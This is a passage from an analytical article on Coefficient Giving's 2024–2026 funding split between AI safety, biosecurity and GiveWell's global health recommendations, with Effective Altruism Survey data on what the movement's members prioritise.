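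The greater difficulty is knowing in which years grants would do more good. Sempere described estimates for long-term causes as very rudimentary, and donors can't identify the better spending plan if they can't tell whether a safety grant buys 2 units of good or 4. He recommended paying for better estimates, which he thought would cost less than $10 million, a trivial sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

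### Spending from 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its total giving was over $650 million in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, and over $1 billion in 2025, according to the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). AI safety's share of the total therefore rose from about a quarter to about a third.

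In October 2023 Open Philanthropy promised $300 million over three years for GiveWell's recommendations, and GiveWell did not expect the support to continue after 2025. Coefficient Giving then announced $175 million for 2026 in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), and raised the amount to $1 billion in July 2026.

| Money committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
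| All causes | Over $650 million | Over $1 billion | Year not complete |
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million | About $100 million | $1 billion |

The first two figures in the last row are averages of the three-year promise. They fit GiveWell's accounts for 2024, when it raised $415 million, including $307 million from other donors.

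While AI spending doubled, support for GiveWell's recommendations held steady in dollars but fell as a share of all giving, from roughly 15 percent in 2024 to 10 percent in 2025. That support then rose about tenfold in dollars. Coefficient Giving also runs its own health programmes, including work on lead exposure and medical research, and says it is significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animals this year. Its total giving grew by about $350 million in 2025. AI and biosecurity accounted for roughly $220 million of the increase, so giving to the other causes combined must have grown too. These figures don't show how much health programmes would have received if Open Philanthropy had never taken up AI.

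The main reason for the $1 billion is that Coefficient Giving expects Good Ventures and other donors to have much more money later, so it wants to save lives now while that is still relatively cheap. Its leaders also think that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that fewer people would need health aid, which is another reason to spend health money sooner. They warn that the fortunes behind this one-off increase are extremely volatile.

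Coefficient Giving also wants the last dollar it spends through GiveWell to do as much good as the last dollar it spends on its own health grants. If one did more, moving money to it would do more good without any extra spending, which is Sempere's point applied within a single worldview. Even within one worldview, the comparison is hard. In 2025 researchers from both organisations assessed a sample of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants were about three times as high as GiveWell's estimates for the same grants. Coefficient Giving decided to give both teams' views equal weight. Together with a correction for how much of the benefit comes from better health, this made GiveWell's recommendations look 44 percent better than before. No similar exercise determines how money is divided between health and AI.

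The people in charge disagree about whether GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants have extra value as diversification. Berger thinks they have some, but Otis Reid, who leads the health work, thinks the comparison of costs and benefits already accounts for it.

Within the movement, Dalva called the larger allocation a bad decision, expecting donations to AI, biosecurity and several other fields to do much more good over ten years. Moskovitz reportedly replied that budgets were surging "across all categories".

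### What the figures count

Small differences in definition can greatly change the apparent growth in spending. The team that handles technical AI safety gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, less than half of the wider category in the table. Comparing the team's 2024 figure with the category's 2025 figure would make spending appear to have grown almost eightfold in a year, when it had roughly doubled or tripled.

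The table also counts each grant in full in the year Coefficient Giving committed the money, even though Epoch AI's $68 million covers three years and Redwood Research's $70 million covers two. A few very large grants can therefore greatly change a year's total. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, although Berger had written in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research.

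Adding up different organisations' totals can also count money twice, because money that Coefficient Giving gives on GiveWell's advice can appear in both sets of accounts. Coefficient Giving's largest grant of any kind went towards a $276 million effort to provide mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving provided $212 million and GiveWell the rest, but only part of the $212 million came out of the allocation for GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell's accounting year also runs from February to January, so its annual totals don't match calendar years.

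### What effective altruists prioritise

The best evidence of what other effective altruists think is the Effective Altruism Survey, not Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune. The survey has collected views on causes from people in the movement since the mid-2010s. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys.

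Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that global poverty was still the most popular single cause. But when people had to choose one broad area, 41 percent chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, more than any other area. When the causes were listed separately, supporters of that area could split their votes among AI, biosecurity and other risks, while supporters of global poverty had only one option.

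In the same survey, 42 percent said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 percent (about 24 percent of all respondents) had left global poverty, and 54 percent (about 23 percent of all respondents) had moved to the long-term future.

Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported results from the 2022 survey and a 2023 supplement. Respondents rated global poverty and AI risk highest, closely followed by biosecurity. About 63 percent gave their highest rating to a cause focused on the long term and 47 percent to one focused on the near term, and many gave it to causes of both kinds.

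AI risk caught up with global health in the movement's opinion, and the two were still level in the 2024 survey. About 70 percent of respondents rated each as a top or near-top priority, with 35 percent calling AI a top priority and 30 percent saying the same of global health. Mental health came last, with 19 percent rating it a top or near-top priority.

The people who answer the survey choose to do so, and they number a few thousand at most. Self-selection is a bigger problem than sample size. A random sample of 2,500 would be accurate to about two percentage points, but nobody has a list of effective altruists to sample from. If 40 percent of them put AI first and those people were twice as likely to fill in the survey, AI would get 57 percent of the answers. This could easily be happening, because the people most involved in the movement tend to favour long-term causes and are probably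 also the most likely to take part. The trend is more reliable than any one year's figure, provided that the same kinds of people keep answering.

Organisations have moved further towards AI than the survey suggests. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on the risks of highly capable AI, although it kept its existing advice on other problems available. Many people first learn about these careers from 80,000 Hours, whose job board Coefficient Giving still recommends to newcomers. If its readers go to work on AI risk, later surveys will probably show more support for that cause, partly because of what 80,000 Hours chose to promote.

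### New donors and GiveWell's plans

In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. It expects the AI boom to produce many more donors, including the Anthropic employees who have pledged to give away their shares. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has also become a funder, and its interests include life sciences and AI safety.

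Money from AI shares suits AI safety better than it suits malaria. If AI progress stalls, the shares will fall, but the danger from AI will probably be less urgent too. Children will still need nets and medicine just as much, and charities that expanded because they expected donations from AI fortunes could run short of money.

GiveWell is nonetheless expanding. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the organization made $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026. Its research team has grown from 38 people to 79 in two years. Its malaria team expects to direct nearly three times as much money as last year, and other researchers are looking into problems new to GiveWell, such as shortages of medical oxygen. About $50 million of this year's grants respond directly to cuts in foreign aid. The lower standard for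 cost-effectiveness may allow about $90 million in grants that GiveWell would otherwise have turned down.

The announcement doesn't mention AI, either as a danger or as a source of money, though GiveWell does expect "substantial new philanthropic resources" in the coming years. GiveWell still focuses on global health and development. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes, and GiveWell says the need far exceeds the money it has. It has promised to tell donors if it ever receives so much money that it thinks they could do more good by giving elsewhere.
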